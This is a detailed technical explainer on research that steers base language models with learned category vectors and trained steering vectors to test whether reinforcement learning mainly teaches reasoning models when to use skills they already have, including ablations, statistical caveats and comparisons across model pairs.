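There are 9,794 training questions. About half come from the MATH training set and the rest from three collections that also cover science and general reasoning, so that every category has enough examples. None of them appears in MATH-500. The reasoning model writes a solution of up to 2,048 tokens to each question. Training then has five steps:

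1. Run the reasoning model's solution through the base model, which predicts the next token at every position.
2. Collect the disagreement positions, where the base model's most likely token differs from the token in the solution.
3. Label each of these positions with a category, by passing the reasoning model's activation there through the sparse autoencoder and taking the strongest feature.
4. Keep at most 64 positions per category from any one solution.
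5. Train the category vectors, together with a small network that sets their strength, so that the steered base model predicts the token in the solution.

During this process, the base model reads the reasoning model's text without generating any of its own. At each position, its input is all the text up to that point, even if it would have written something different several sentences earlier.

Some disagreements are accidental, because the reasoning model samples tokens at random. Suppose both models give "So" a probability of 60% and "Thus" 40%. At the sampling temperature used here, 0.6, the reasoning model writes "Thus" about a third of the time, and the procedure counts this as a disagreement even though the models' predictions are identical. Such cases add noise to the training data.

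At a disagreement position with category c, the method changes the base model's activation h to

h' = h + α(h, c) · V_c

V_c is the category vector and α(h, c) is its strength. The strength network computes α from the base model's activation, so the same vector can have a strong effect at one position and almost none at another. The network has one layer of 512 units that all categories share, followed by a separate output for each category. The output is always positive, so the network can't reverse a vector.

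This network is much larger than the set of vectors. In the 32B pair, the network has about 2.6 million weights, while the 15 vectors, with 5,120 entries each, contain about 77,000 numbers in total. But the network can only set how far to move along a direction that the category has already fixed.

Training minimises the average surprise of the steered base model at the reasoning model's tokens, with equal weight for each category:

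L = (1/|C|) Σ_(c∈C) (1/|P_c|) Σ_(p∈P_c) −log q(y_p)

Here C is the set of categories present in a small batch of examples, and P_c is the set of disagreement positions with category c. y_p is the solution's token at position p, and q(y_p) is the probability that the steered base model gives it. Without equal weighting, common categories would dominate the loss. If a batch has 40 calculation positions with an average loss of 1 and two checking positions with an average loss of 4, a plain average over positions is 1.14, and the checking positions barely affect it. The balanced loss is 2.5, and checking contributes four times as much to it as calculation does.

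The loss covers only disagreement positions. Training therefore does nothing to make a vector harmless at other positions.

Results varied noticeably between training runs, so Venhoff and colleagues trained three sets of vectors and networks for each pair of models, starting from different random values. They built a hybrid from each set and measured the gap recovered on 788 held-out questions:

gap recovered = (hybrid accuracy − base accuracy) / (reasoning-model accuracy − base accuracy)

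If the base model scores 40%, the reasoning model 60% and the hybrid 55%, the hybrid has recovered 75% of the gap. The researchers used only the best of the three sets for their benchmark tests. They did not use the benchmark questions to choose it, so the choice does not bias those scores, but a typical run would probably do somewhat worse. This matters more for developing a dependable method than for finding out whether suitable vectors exist.

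### Generating text with two models

During testing, the base model receives a minimal prompt, "Answer the following question", with no instruction to reason step by step. Venhoff and colleagues chose this so that any reasoning behaviour would come from the steering and not from the prompt. The hybrid then repeats this loop for each token:

1. Both models read the text so far and predict the next token.
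2. If they predict the same token, the hybrid keeps it without any steering.
3. If they differ, the sparse autoencoder reads the category from the reasoning model's activation.
4. The strength network sets α, and the method adds α · V_c to the base model's activation.
5. The hybrid writes the token that the steered base model now predicts, and both models continue from there.

In an invented example with the 7B pair, the hybrid has written "The train covers 180 km in 3 hours." The base model predicts "The" as the next word, with a probability of 45% against 30% for "Now". The reasoning model predicts "Now", so the predictions differ. The strongest feature in the reasoning model's activation is "performing calculation steps", and the strength network returns 1.5.

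If the base model's activation is (3, 3, 3) and the category vector is (0.4, −0.2, 0.8), adding 1.5 times the vector gives a steered activation of (3.6, 2.7, 4.2). After the remaining layers process it, "Now" has a probability of 55% and "The" 20%, so the hybrid writes "Now". At the next few positions, both models predict ", divide the distance by the time", and the hybrid keeps these tokens unsteered. The base model has supplied the operation, and the intervention only affected how the sentence began. If the steered base model had predicted "Next" instead, the hybrid would have written "Next", whether or not the reasoning model predicted it.

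The reasoning model has to run at every step, because the loop can't detect a disagreement without its prediction. The 32B pair therefore requires running two models of equal size, plus another pass through part of the base model for every steered token. Anyone who only wanted the answers would do better to run the reasoning model alone. The hybrid is useful for testing an explanation, not for saving compute. In their lay summary, Venhoff and colleagues suggest that their findings point to more efficient ways of drawing out a base model's abilities, but these would need a steering rule that works without the reasoning model. The hybrid doesn't supply one, because it uses the rule inside the reasoning model without identifying it.

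The next table shows how often the hybrid steered on MATH-500 and which categories it used most. The figures in brackets are shares of the steered tokens.

| Reasoning model | Tokens steered | Most used categories |
|---|---|---|
| Open-Reasoner-Zero-0.5B | 5.9% | Algebraic manipulation (36%), answer declarations (28%) |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero-1.5B | 4.9% | Substitution and computation (19%), functional explanation (17%), step-by-step planning (17%) |
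| Open-Reasoner-Zero-7B | 5.9% | Stepwise analysis (29%), performing calculation steps (25%) |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B | 12.2% | Performing calculations (37%), numeric calculation steps (12%) |
| QwQ-32B | 22.7% | Arithmetic computation (27%), self-checks such as "Let me think" (18%) |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 12.9% | Problem restatement (82%), markers such as "Wait" (17%) |

With the models trained only by reinforcement learning, the hybrid mostly steers towards ordinary solution steps, as those models' categories would suggest. With the distilled 14B model, it uses one vector for most of the steering, so the five categories provide little variety.

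### Steering compared with copying tokens

A simpler hybrid would use the reasoning model's token wherever the two models disagree, without any steering. If both models always choose their most likely token, every token in the hybrid's solution is either one they agree on or one copied from the reasoning model. The hybrid therefore reproduces the reasoning model's solution exactly and recovers 100% of the gap.

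*Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes this experiment and reports that the corrected base model matches the RL-trained model exactly. That match was guaranteed, so it is not informative, but only 1.0% to 4.1% of tokens needed correcting. This suggests that the two models would write most of the same text if they always started from the same point.

*What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) uses a version called RL-REPLACE. When the two models' most likely tokens agree, the base model samples a token from its own predictions, so the match is not automatic. When they differ, the decoder takes the RL-trained model's most likely token. These replacements made up about 4% of all tokens. In an analysis of 38 responses, 3.9% of the replacements did not change the text, because different tokens can spell the same characters. A few of the disagreements in Venhoff and colleagues' hybrid may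 also leave the text unchanged.

Copying a token passes on much more information than naming a category. Qwen's vocabulary has roughly 150,000 tokens, so a copied token can carry up to about 17 bits, while a choice among 10 or 15 categories carries at most 3.3 or 3.9 bits. The score of Venhoff and colleagues' hybrid therefore measures how much of the reasoning model's advantage remains when that model can pass on only a category at each disagreement.

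However, the disagreement itself also provides information. Suppose the base model gives "multiply" a 50% probability and "divide" 45%. If the reasoning model disagrees with "multiply", the answer is very likely "divide". To test how much the particular correction matters, *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning* includes a control that inserts a random choice from the base model's 20 most likely tokens at the same positions. A stricter control would always insert the base model's second choice. If that worked nearly as well as steering, the category vectors would add little.

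Comparing only the most likely tokens also treats minor and major disagreements alike. *Reasoning Can Be Restored by Correcting a Few Decision Tokens* (2026) instead uses a continuous score. One version is the average surprisal of the base model's choices under the reasoning model:

s = −Σ p_b(v) log p_r(v), summed over the tokens v

Here p_b and p_r are the probabilities that the base model and the reasoning model give to token v. If the base model gives two tokens 51% and 49% and the reasoning model gives them 49% and 51%, the models' most likely tokens differ, but s is only 0.69. If the base model gives the first token 95% and the reasoning model gives it 2%, s is 3.7. Venhoff and colleagues' hybrid would steer in both cases, although the models hardly differ in the first.

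The base model's own uncertainty may be enough to locate many of these positions without a second model, though not to determine what the correction should be. In *Nudging* (2024), an earlier method, the base model writes alone until the probability of its most likely token falls below a threshold. A small model already trained further, for example to follow instructions, then supplies the next word. *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning* found that correcting tokens only where the base model was uncertain worked nearly as well as correcting every disagreement.

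### A problem from MATH-500

Venhoff and colleagues illustrate the hybrid with Qwen2.5-32B as the base model and Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B as the reasoning model. The problem is to find the largest possible value of |a| + |b| + |c| for a quadratic function f(x) = ax² + bx + c that stays between −1 and 1 for every x from 0 to 1.

The hybrid first evaluates the function at 0, 1 and ½, which gives three constraints:

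|c| ≤ 1, |a + b + c| ≤ 1 and |a/4 + b/2 + c| ≤ 1

The model then writes a Python program to find the maximum and reports an answer of 1. A correct program would not have returned 1, and nothing in the generation loop runs code, so the model probably invented the output. It writes that this "seems to be an underestimation" and proposes checking by hand. It tries a = 8, b = −8 and c = 1, finds that they satisfy all three constraints, and adds their absolute values to get 17. This is the correct answer, and the base model did not reach it without steering.

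The hybrid has not proved that 17 is the maximum. It says only that there do not seem to be better values. Yet its three constraints are enough for a short proof, since

a = 2f(0) + 2f(1) − 4f(½) and b = −3f(0) − f(1) + 4f(½)

Each value of f is at most 1 in absolute value, so |a| and |b| are at most 8, |c| is at most 1, and their sum is at most 17. The hybrid found the right values by trial and left out this step.

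The example shows a base model rejecting its first answer and trying another approach, which Ward and colleagues' vector failed to make Llama do. It is less clear that a category vector caused this. Steering occurred at about 12% of positions and involved six categories, mainly calculation and breaking the problem into parts. "Evaluating options", the category whose sentences often begin with "However" or "But", was not one of the six. The base model may have expressed the doubt without steering at that point, or a vector for another category may have prompted it. Earlier steering could also have produced text that doubt would naturally follow. To find out, one would have to restart generation just before "However" with steering off.

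### Removing one part at a time

Venhoff and colleagues replaced or removed parts of the hybrid one at a time in the 1.5B and 32B Open-Reasoner-Zero pairs to find out which ones matter. A negative gap recovered means the hybrid did worse than the unsteered base model. For example, if the base model scores 40% and the reasoning model 60%, a gap recovered of −28% means the hybrid scores 34.4%.

| Version of the hybrid | Gap recovered |
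|---|---|
| Full method | About 77% |
| Random category at each disagreement | 20–28% |
| Random vectors instead of category vectors | −28% (1.5B), −13% (32B) |
| Strength network alone, without the category vectors | −8% (1.5B), −1% (32B) |
| Steering at random positions | −8% (1.5B), 28% (32B) |

The small differences in the table mean little, because they could be sampling error. On a 500-question test with a 20-point gap, for example, the standard error of a single accuracy score could be as much as 11% of the gap. The drop from 77% to 28% or less is much too large to be sampling error.

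Random vectors made the base model worse, so it is not true that any disturbance at a disagreement helps. This result is also some evidence that the disagreement signal is not enough by itself, because pushing the base model away from its first choice did not improve its solutions. It doesn't replace a test with the base model's second choice, though, since a random push may produce a token that is worse than both the first and second choices.

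The strength network has most of the trained weights and responds to the base model's activation at every steered position, so it could in principle have learned something about the problems. But it fails without the category vectors, so the gain also depends on the directions of those vectors and not on the network alone.

Choosing the category at random keeps the trained vectors and the disagreement positions but no longer matches vectors to positions. The score is much lower, so the vectors are not interchangeable, and the reasoning model's choice of category contributes a large part of the gain. But a random choice is correct only 7% to 10% of the time and still achieves between a quarter and just over a third of the full effect, so the vectors probably share something useful, such as a shift towards the reasoning model's general style. The cue-word objection applies here too. Training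 rewards only the next token, so a vector for calculation might mainly promote words that often begin a calculation.

In the October 2025 version, most of the improvement came from a shared component of this kind, a general bias vector that made answers more self-contained and explanatory whatever the category. With QwQ-32B as the reasoning model, the bias vector alone recovered 58% of the gap on MATH-500, compared with 91% for the full hybrid. Adding random vectors to the bias vector, or choosing the categories at random, recovered 60% to 63%. The 2026 version has no separate bias vector, so its ablations test the category vectors more strictly.

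Steering at random positions rules out the idea that the category vectors help equally well wherever the method applies them. This is the most direct test of timing, but it changes two things at once. A hybrid that steers at a random 12% of positions misses about 88% of the disagreements, and it also steers at many positions where the base model already had the right token. The vectors were not trained at those positions and may do damage there. Steering at only some of the disagreements, and nowhere else, would separate the effect of missing the right positions from the effect of steering at the wrong ones.

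## How much of the gap the hybrid closes, and what that shows

For models trained only by reinforcement learning, the hybrid recovers about 76% of the accuracy gap between the base model and the reasoning model. For distilled models, it recovers 11%, according to the abstract of the 2026 paper. Venhoff and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning mainly teaches a model when to use mechanisms the base model already has, whereas distillation adds new ones. This conclusion is narrower than their October 2025 claim and is based on different evidence.

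### How the claim changed

Venhoff and colleagues posted the first version on 8 October 2025, revised it twice that month, and had it accepted at a NeurIPS workshop. It covered five pairs of models, four with a distilled reasoning model and one with QwQ-32B. The table gives the accuracy of the base model, the hybrid and the reasoning model, in that order, with the gap recovered in brackets.

| Reasoning model | GSM8K | MATH-500 |
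|---|---|---|
| Distilled Qwen-1.5B | 83.8, 80.8, 80.8 (0%) | 66.2, 68.4, 78.6 (18%) |
| Distilled Llama-8B | 37.8, 63.4, 83.4 (56%) | 27.8, 29.6, 79.8 (3%) |
| Distilled Qwen-14B | 90.8, 93.0, 94.2 (65%) | 58.6, 75.4, 86.4 (60%) |
| Distilled Qwen-32B | 92.6, 94.4, 94.8 (82%) | 59.4, 74.6, 86.0 (57%) |
| QwQ-32B | 92.6, 94.8, 96.4 (58%) | 63.4, 84.4, 86.4 (91%) |

The abstract reported the best of these ten results, up to 91% of the gap recovered while steering only 12% of tokens. Some of the other percentages rest on very few questions. On GSM8K, the distilled 32B model beat its base model by 2.2 points, which is 11 questions if the test had 500, as the scores suggest. In the first row, the reasoning model did worse than the base model. The formula would give the hybrid 100% recovery for losing the same three points, but the researchers listed 0%. Qwen2.5-32B has two scores on MATH-500.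 With the higher one, recovery for the distilled 32B model would be 50%, not 57%.

From these results, Venhoff and colleagues concluded that reinforcement learning primarily teaches a model when to use existing skills, and suggested that distillation may do the same. But only one of the five reasoning models, QwQ-32B, was itself trained with reinforcement learning.

The October hybrid also got more help from the reasoning model. At each steered token it tried several steering strengths and, for the smaller models, several spans of earlier tokens, up to 50 combinations. It then kept the token that the reasoning model gave the highest probability. With fewer combinations, recovery for the distilled 14B model on MATH-500 was 39% instead of 60%, and the Llama hybrid scored 5.4 points below its base model instead of 1.8 above it. The reasoning model was therefore helping to choose the tokens as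 well as the categories.

In the 2026 version, Venhoff and colleagues dropped this selection step and the shared bias vector, replaced an instruction to reason step by step with a bare prompt, and added the four Open-Reasoner-Zero models. In an earlier abstract on the ICML website, they counted five RL-trained models, presumably including QwQ-32B, and wrote that distillation "affects the mechanisms themselves". In the final abstract, they count four RL-trained models and one mixed case, and write that distillation "installs new ones".

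| Reasoning models | October 2025 | ICML 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Four Open-Reasoner-Zero models | – | About 76% |
| QwQ-32B | 75% | About 20% |
| Four distilled models | 43% | About 8.5% |

The October figures here are simple averages over the two tests. The published 11% is the average for the distilled models only if QwQ-32B counts as one of them. The four distilled pairs average about 8.5%, so QwQ-32B would need roughly 20% for all five to average 11% (5 × 11 − 4 × 8.5 = 21).

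So under the stricter method, the pair of models behind the original 91% recovers about a fifth of its gap. This does not undermine the contrast between training routes, since all nine pairs went through the same method. But the amount of recovery depends heavily on the method, so a low figure may reflect the method as much as the model.

### The RL-trained pairs by size

On MATH-500, Qwen2.5-32B scores 61.1% without steering, the hybrid 81.8%, and Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B 95.8%. The gap recovered is

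(81.8 − 61.1) / (95.8 − 61.1) = 20.7 / 34.7 ≈ 60%

Out of 500 problems, the hybrid solves about 100 more than the base model and about 70 fewer than the RL-trained model. This is a large gain for an intervention that leaves the base model's weights unchanged. We can't tell from accuracy alone whether the remaining 14-point gap comes from mechanisms the base model lacks, from vectors that work imperfectly, or from information that a category cannot carry.

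Recovery also varies with model size. On the tests drawn from MATH, it is 95% to 107% for the 0.5B pair but only 49% to 60% for the 7B and 32B pairs. The gap for the 0.5B pair is less than 10 points, so small errors in accuracy can change its recovery figure substantially. If the gap were 8 points and the model solved a quarter of 500 problems, the standard error of a single accuracy score would be about 2 points, or a quarter of the gap. Complete recovery would then be hard to distinguish from 75% recovery.

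The 76% is probably a simple average of percentages, which would count small gaps as much as large ones. If the hybrid closed all of an 8-point gap and 60% of a 35-point gap, its average recovery would be 80%, but it would have gained only 29 of the 43 points, or 67%. The claim that reinforcement learning mostly teaches timing best fits the smallest model, whose accuracy reinforcement learning improved least.

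### From recovery to "when, not how"

Venhoff and colleagues argue that the base model must carry out the reasoning steps itself, since the hybrid's text comes from the base model's original weights and the reasoning model contributes only the steering decisions. They infer that if those decisions bring the base model's performance close to the RL-trained model's, they account for most of what reinforcement learning added. If they don't, as with the distilled models, training must have changed the steps themselves.

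One objection is that the vectors might just push the base model towards the right words. In the October version, Venhoff and colleagues replied that 15 vectors hold far too little information to produce suitable text for hundreds of different problems. That is true of the vectors, but the hybrid also receives decisions about when to steer and which category to use. In the October runs with QwQ-32B, it steered an average of 98 tokens per MATH-500 problem. Each choice of category conveys at most 3.9 bits, so the choices could convey up to about 380 bits per problem, not counting the information in their positions. The true amount is probably much lower, because the categories are partly predictable and each vector only loosely determines the next token, but it is still more than a fixed set of vectors could supply.

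Some of those decisions may also depend on the RL-trained model having carried out the step, so the experiment may not fully separate timing from execution. Suppose the base model is about to write that 17 × 6 is 112. The RL-trained model predicts 102, and because the two disagree, the hybrid steers with a calculation vector. If the steering happens to make the base model write 102, the correction came from the RL-trained model's arithmetic, but this framework counts it as a better sense of when to calculate. Similarly, deciding when to check may depend on having already detected an error.

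Besides accuracy, the paper offers training loss as evidence. The category vectors reach a far lower loss for the purely RL-trained models than for the distilled ones, meaning that the steered base model gives a higher probability to the tokens the RL-trained models wrote. Venhoff and colleagues call the accuracy and loss findings independent. The measurements are separate, but both use the same vectors, and vectors that fail in training will probably produce a weak hybrid. The loss also depends on wording. A distilled model imitates DeepSeek-R1's style, so the base model may give the distilled model's next token a low probability even when the reasoning step is ordinary.

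The vectors may also not come entirely from the base model. Training fits them to the reasoning model's solutions, so they could easily capture one of that model's habits, such as writing every calculation out in full.

A small trained change can have a large effect without a reasoning model to time it. Venhoff and colleagues cite a study by Ward, Riechers and Shai, who recovered 73% to 90% of reasoning performance with rank-1 adapters. Such an adapter changes a weight matrix by the product of two vectors and stays active throughout. The small size of an intervention is therefore not by itself evidence that training taught the model when to use behaviours it already had.

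The results concern some mechanisms much more than others. In the RL-trained pairs, most steering is towards calculation and breaking a problem into parts. Similarly, in the October runs with QwQ-32B on MATH-500, stating known equations, presenting conclusions, numeric computation and planning the next step each accounted for 20% to 25% of the steered tokens. A base model trained on many worked solutions should already be able to do these things. Backtracking, which prompted much of the interest in reasoning models, plays little part in the gains, so the 76% is weak evidence that base models already know how to backtrack.

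### What a better prompt would do

The bare prompt in the 2026 version lowers the base model's starting score on at least one test. On GSM8K, Qwen2.5-32B scores 69.5% with this prompt. The *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024) reports 92.9% for the same model when the prompt contains four worked examples.

The examples are not even necessary. In October, Venhoff and colleagues measured 92.6% for this base model with a prompt that only asked it to explain its reasoning step by step. Even if the reasoning model answered every question correctly, the change of prompt would recover

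(92.6 − 69.5) / (100 − 69.5) ≈ 76%

of the gap. Against 96.4%, QwQ-32B's score in the October version, it would recover 86%.

This result partly supports the claim in the paper's title. If one sentence of instruction is enough, the base model already had the ability to solve these problems. But the instruction comes before the problem and contains no information about when to calculate, plan or check. On GSM8K, the base model may fall short largely because nothing prompts it to write out its working at all. A vector that gets it started could have the same effect as the instruction, so recovery on this test is poor evidence about the timing of individual steps.

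Competition mathematics is different. The scores in the first two columns below come from the *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* and were measured with four examples in the prompt. The last column gives the unsteered score that Venhoff and colleagues measured on MATH-500, a subset of the MATH test questions, using the bare prompt.

| Base model | GSM8K, four examples | MATH, four examples | MATH-500, bare prompt |
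|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 68.5% | 35.0% | 39.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 85.4% | 49.8% | 63.9% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 92.9% | 57.7% | 61.1% |

Examples in the prompt do not raise these models above their bare-prompt scores on MATH problems, although the two sets of questions differ. The step-by-step instruction also made little difference, since Qwen2.5-32B scored 59.4% and 63.4% with it in October. The hybrid scored 81.8%, well above all of these, so ordinary prompting doesn't explain the gain on MATH-500.

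In the last column, the 7B base model scores higher than the 32B one, although the scores with examples are in the expected order. The bare prompt may suit some sizes better than others, or the 32B model may more often give its answer in a form that the grader rejects. In either case, part of the 32B gap would come from how the question or the answer is presented.

Testing the same base model with and without steering, under both the bare prompt and the step-by-step prompt, would settle how much steering adds. If the hybrid keeps its advantage with the step-by-step prompt, the category vectors contribute something that the instruction does not. The October version used the step-by-step prompt for both the base model and the hybrid, but it used the older steering method and had no model trained by reinforcement learning alone.

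### Low recovery for distilled models

The claim that distillation installs new mechanisms relies on a failure, but Venhoff and colleagues concede that this failure could also mean the vectors are too weak. In October they explained the poor results of the two smallest pairs in a similar way, suggesting that the steering directions for those pairs might be less clean.

The October results make this concern more serious. With the older method, the distilled 14B and 32B pairs recovered 57% to 60% of the gap on MATH-500. For the 14B pair, the hybrid relied mostly on the same two categories as in the 2026 version, problem restatement and markers such as "Hmm" or "Wait". Either the bias vector and the reasoning model's choice of tokens produced most of the earlier recovery, or the newer method fails to bring out something that the older one did. Adding the bias vector and the token choice back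 to the 2026 hybrid one at a time would show which explanation is right.

The training solutions stopped at 2,048 tokens, which could also put distilled models at a disadvantage. In Chen and colleagues' tests on MATH-500, the distilled 1.5B and 7B models averaged well over 3,000 tokens per solution. Much of their rechecking comes after a first answer, so the limit may cut off many of the steps that make these models different. The Open-Reasoner-Zero models would lose less if their solutions are shorter.

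Another problem is that the distilled models' own scores in the 2026 paper look high. The table compares their MATH-500 accuracy in that paper and in the October version with DeepSeek's published scores, as listed in *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025).

| Distilled model | DeepSeek | October 2025 | ICML 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-1.5B | 83.9% | 78.6% | 93.4% |
| Qwen-14B | 93.9% | 86.4% | 97.0% |
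| Qwen-32B | 94.3% | 86.0% | 97.5% |

*A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025), an independent evaluation, measured 84.9% for the 1.5B model, close to DeepSeek's figure. The 32B model scored 97.5%, slightly above the 97.3% that Guo and colleagues report in *DeepSeek-R1* for its teacher, the full R1. One possible cause is a more lenient grader, which would also raise the scores of the base models and hybrids.

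An inflated score for the reasoning model widens the gap and lowers the recovery, but not by enough to matter here. For the 32B pair, if the base model scores 61.1%, lowering the reasoning model's score from 97.5% to 94.3% shrinks the gap from 36.4 to 33.2 points and multiplies the recovery by 1.1. For the 1.5B pair, with the October base score of 66.2%, the factor is about 1.5, which would raise a recovery of 8.5% to 13%, still far below 76%.

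The contrast between training routes is most convincing at 32B, where Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B, QwQ-32B and the distilled model share a base model. On MATH-500, the gap is 35 points for Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B and 36 for the distilled model, so gap size is unlikely to explain why hybrids do so much better with RL-trained models. Something about the distilled models makes them harder to reconstruct from the base model.

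The remaining gap need not come from a new mechanism. The student models learned both R1's reasoning and its writing style from DeepSeek's training set. If a distilled model solves a problem using operations the base model already has, but writes in a style the base model wouldn't use, the two will often predict different tokens for reasons that have little to do with mathematics. A category of reasoning behaviour would then be a poor summary of what has to change.

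One could test this by fine-tuning a fresh copy of Qwen2.5-32B on solutions written by the RL-trained Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B. If the hybrid recovered most of the gap for this distilled model, that would rule out supervised training as the cause of low recovery and make the teacher's text the more likely cause. If recovery stayed near 10%, the conclusion about distillation would be much stronger.

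### Whether steering triggers the same computation

Even a successful hybrid may not use the mechanism its category names suggest. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (Shih, Winnicki and Darve, 2026) examines how a steering vector can produce the right output without recreating the internal state that normally leads to it.

The researchers began with a case where the right internal state is known. They trained 7B models to follow a sequence of moves and write down the state after each one. Part of the state was a hidden bit that depended on the order of the moves. They then changed this bit inside the model, without changing the written text, and checked the model's next state. If the model computes from the edited value, it should apply the next move to the edited state.

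In two versions of the task, the next state matched the edited value in 80% and 91% of cases, compared with about 2% for edits of equal rank in random directions. When the researchers changed the upcoming move, the model's answer changed to match. The edit had therefore given the model a state to work from, rather than just pushing it towards a particular answer.

Judged by its outputs, a conventional steering vector for the same task worked almost as well. In one version, it produced the intended next state in 64% of held-out cases. But only 6% to 13% of the vector's squared length lay in the part of activation space that held the hidden bit, so the two interventions made mostly different changes inside the model.

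Shih and colleagues then tested steering on two simple language tasks, turning verbs into the past tense with a Qwen model and translating English into Spanish with a Llama model. Each prompt had ten examples, which demonstrated the task in the correct version and had mismatched answers in the shuffled version. The researchers gave the model the shuffled version and tried to make it behave as if it had read the correct one. For reference, they copied in the activations from the correct version at the chosen layer and every later one, and counted the resulting improvement as 100%.

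| Change made at one layer | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Activation copied from the correct version | 1% | −2% |
| Steering vector at its usual length | 54% | 82% |
| Steering vector at the length of the natural change | 0.7% | 1.7% |

The effective vectors were 77 and 26 times as long as the typical difference between the model's activations on the two versions. When scaled to that typical length, they had almost no effect, and neither did the model's own activation from the correct version. The long vectors therefore do not restore the state that the model normally reaches at that layer.

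The study also shows why random vectors are a weak control. In Qwen, a random vector of the same length as the intended one had an effect of 17.5%, but three vectors built from related activations or from another task reached 61% to 67%, more than the intended vector. In Llama, only the intended vector worked well. So for the reasoning hybrid, a trained category vector chosen at random is a better control than a random vector.

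Shih and colleagues tested only one language task and one layer per model, chose settings where steering worked well, and intervened at the last token of the prompt. They did not study long reasoning, and the relevant state could lie elsewhere in the network. Their results also leave much of the evidence from the hybrid intact. If a base model solves another 100 problems with about an eighth of its tokens steered, it must be doing much of the mathematics, whether or not it does so naturally. But this doesn't show that the steered base model checks a result by the same process as the RL-trained model, or that reinforcement learning works by activating that process.

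A researcher could test the category vectors similarly, by taking partial solutions that differ only in whether the last line contains a mistake and steering the base model towards checking in both. If the vector triggers real checking, the model should correct the wrong line and accept the right one. If the model writes "Let me check" and gives much the same verdict in both cases, the vector has produced the wording of a check without the checking. Comparing the length of the added vector with the difference between natural activations would show how far steering moves the base model from its usual states.

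### One recipe and one base family

All four RL-trained pairs come from Open-Reasoner-Zero. They share a training method, a set of mostly mathematical problems and a family of base models, so they are closer to one experiment at four sizes than to four separate tests. Their training also has no supervised stage, whereas many reasoning models combine supervised training with reinforcement learning. QwQ-32B is the only model in the nine pairs trained with both, and its recovery is much closer to that of the distilled models.

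The base model's family may matter as much as the training method. Qwen2.5 models already solve many competition problems before any reasoning training, and some Qwen models improve even when reinforcement learning rewards them at random. If their original training included a lot of text that resembles worked reasoning, reinforcement learning would have less to teach them. Llama-3.1-8B is the only non-Qwen base model in the nine pairs, and its reasoning partner was trained by distillation. The pair's low recovery could therefore reflect the base model, the training method or both.

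Li and colleagues steered the Open-Reasoner-Zero models rather than their base models, so their work does not retest what the base models can do. A proper repeat needs a base model from another family and a descendant of it trained only by reinforcement learning. Ideally, it would also include problems outside mathematics. DeepSeek-R1-Zero would qualify, although the hybrid would have to run both it and its very large base model for every token. A smaller Llama pair would take less compute to test, and a distilled model trained from the same Llama base would show whether the contrast between training routes appears there as well.

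## Training only steering vectors with reinforcement learning

The hybrid needs a reasoning model at every token to determine where to steer. Other researchers instead freeze the original model, add one vector per layer, and use reinforcement learning to train only those vectors. The same vectors apply at every token of every problem, so only the original network can determine when to calculate or check. On mathematics tests, this method often recovers most of the gain from training all the weights. The result suggests that models need few new mechanisms to improve, but it complicates the idea that reinforcement learning teaches them when to use behaviours they already have.

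### How the training works

Sinii, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2025), in *Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation*, add a vector s_ℓ to the residual stream after every layer ℓ:

h'_ℓ = h_ℓ + s_ℓ

The vectors start at zero, so the model initially behaves as before. For each problem x, it writes N solutions, and each solution y earns a reward r of 1 if its answer is right and 0 otherwise. Training then follows the policy gradient, the direction of change that raises the expected reward fastest:

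∇J = E[(r(x, y) − b(x)) ∇ log π(y | x)], where b(x) = (1/N) Σ r(x, y)

Here π(y | x) is the probability that the model gives to the whole solution y, and the baseline b(x) is the average reward for problem x. Unlike the formula for R1-Zero, this one doesn't divide by the standard deviation, so if 4 of 16 solutions are right, the right ones get a weight of +0.75 and the wrong ones get −0.25.

The more important difference is how much the gradient can change. Because the method adds the same vector at every position p, the gradient for that vector is a sum over positions:

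∇ log π(y | x) with respect to s_ℓ = Σ_p ∂ log π(y | x) / ∂h_(ℓ,p)

If a solution would benefit from a push in one direction at one token and an equal push in the opposite direction at another, the two cancel. Training can therefore add to the vector only changes that help on balance across tokens and problems.

Qwen2.5-1.5B has 28 layers and a residual stream of 1,536 numbers, so there are 28 × 1,536 = 43,008 numbers to train, or about one for every 36,000 weights in the model.

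### Comparison with full training

Sinii and colleagues trained four models in this way and compared them with copies in which reinforcement learning could change every weight. The table gives accuracy before training, after full training and after vector-only training, in that order. In each column, training and test questions come from the same dataset.

| Model | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.6, 78.9, 73.8 | 1.5, 44.5, 51.4 |
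| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 29.3, 86.5, 79.9 | 28.7, 70.4, 65.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.1, 76.5, 70.4 | 0.8, 27.4, 22.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 66.0, 87.2, 87.2 | 32.5, 52.4, 50.8 |

Sinii and colleagues also trained on each dataset and tested on the other. Across all 16 comparisons, the vectors scored between 6.9 points below full training and 7.9 points above it. The team suggests that the vectors sometimes score higher because training so few numbers limits overfitting. Full training might also have done better with other settings, since they tried only a narrow range.

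Some of the starting scores are far too low to reflect what the models can do. Qwen2.5-1.5B scores 0.6% on GSM8K here but 68.5% in Qwen's own tests with four worked examples in the prompt. The reward requires the answer to appear inside a particular LaTeX command, so training probably first teaches the model how to present an answer. The vectors add about 73 points measured from 0.6%, but only about 5 measured from 68.5%.

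On MATH, the same model does seem to gain more than a format. It reaches 51.4% with vectors, compared with the 39.1% that Venhoff and colleagues measured using their bare prompt. There is no such sign for Llama-3.1-8B, which reached only 27.4% even with full training. Venhoff and colleagues got about the same score, 27.8%, in October 2025 by instructing it to reason step by step. For this model, the vectors recovered most of the gain from full training, but a better prompt might have provided that gain too.

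### One layer at a time

When every layer has a vector, it is hard to tell which vectors matter. In *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2026) therefore trained a vector at only one layer, in a separate run for each layer. They used Qwen2.5-Math-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which is not a base model because it had already been trained to follow instructions. The table shows average accuracy on six mathematics tests, with tokens sampled in every row except the second.

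| Version | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 14.3% | 11.7% |
| Untrained, greedy decoding | 24.8% | 21.5% |
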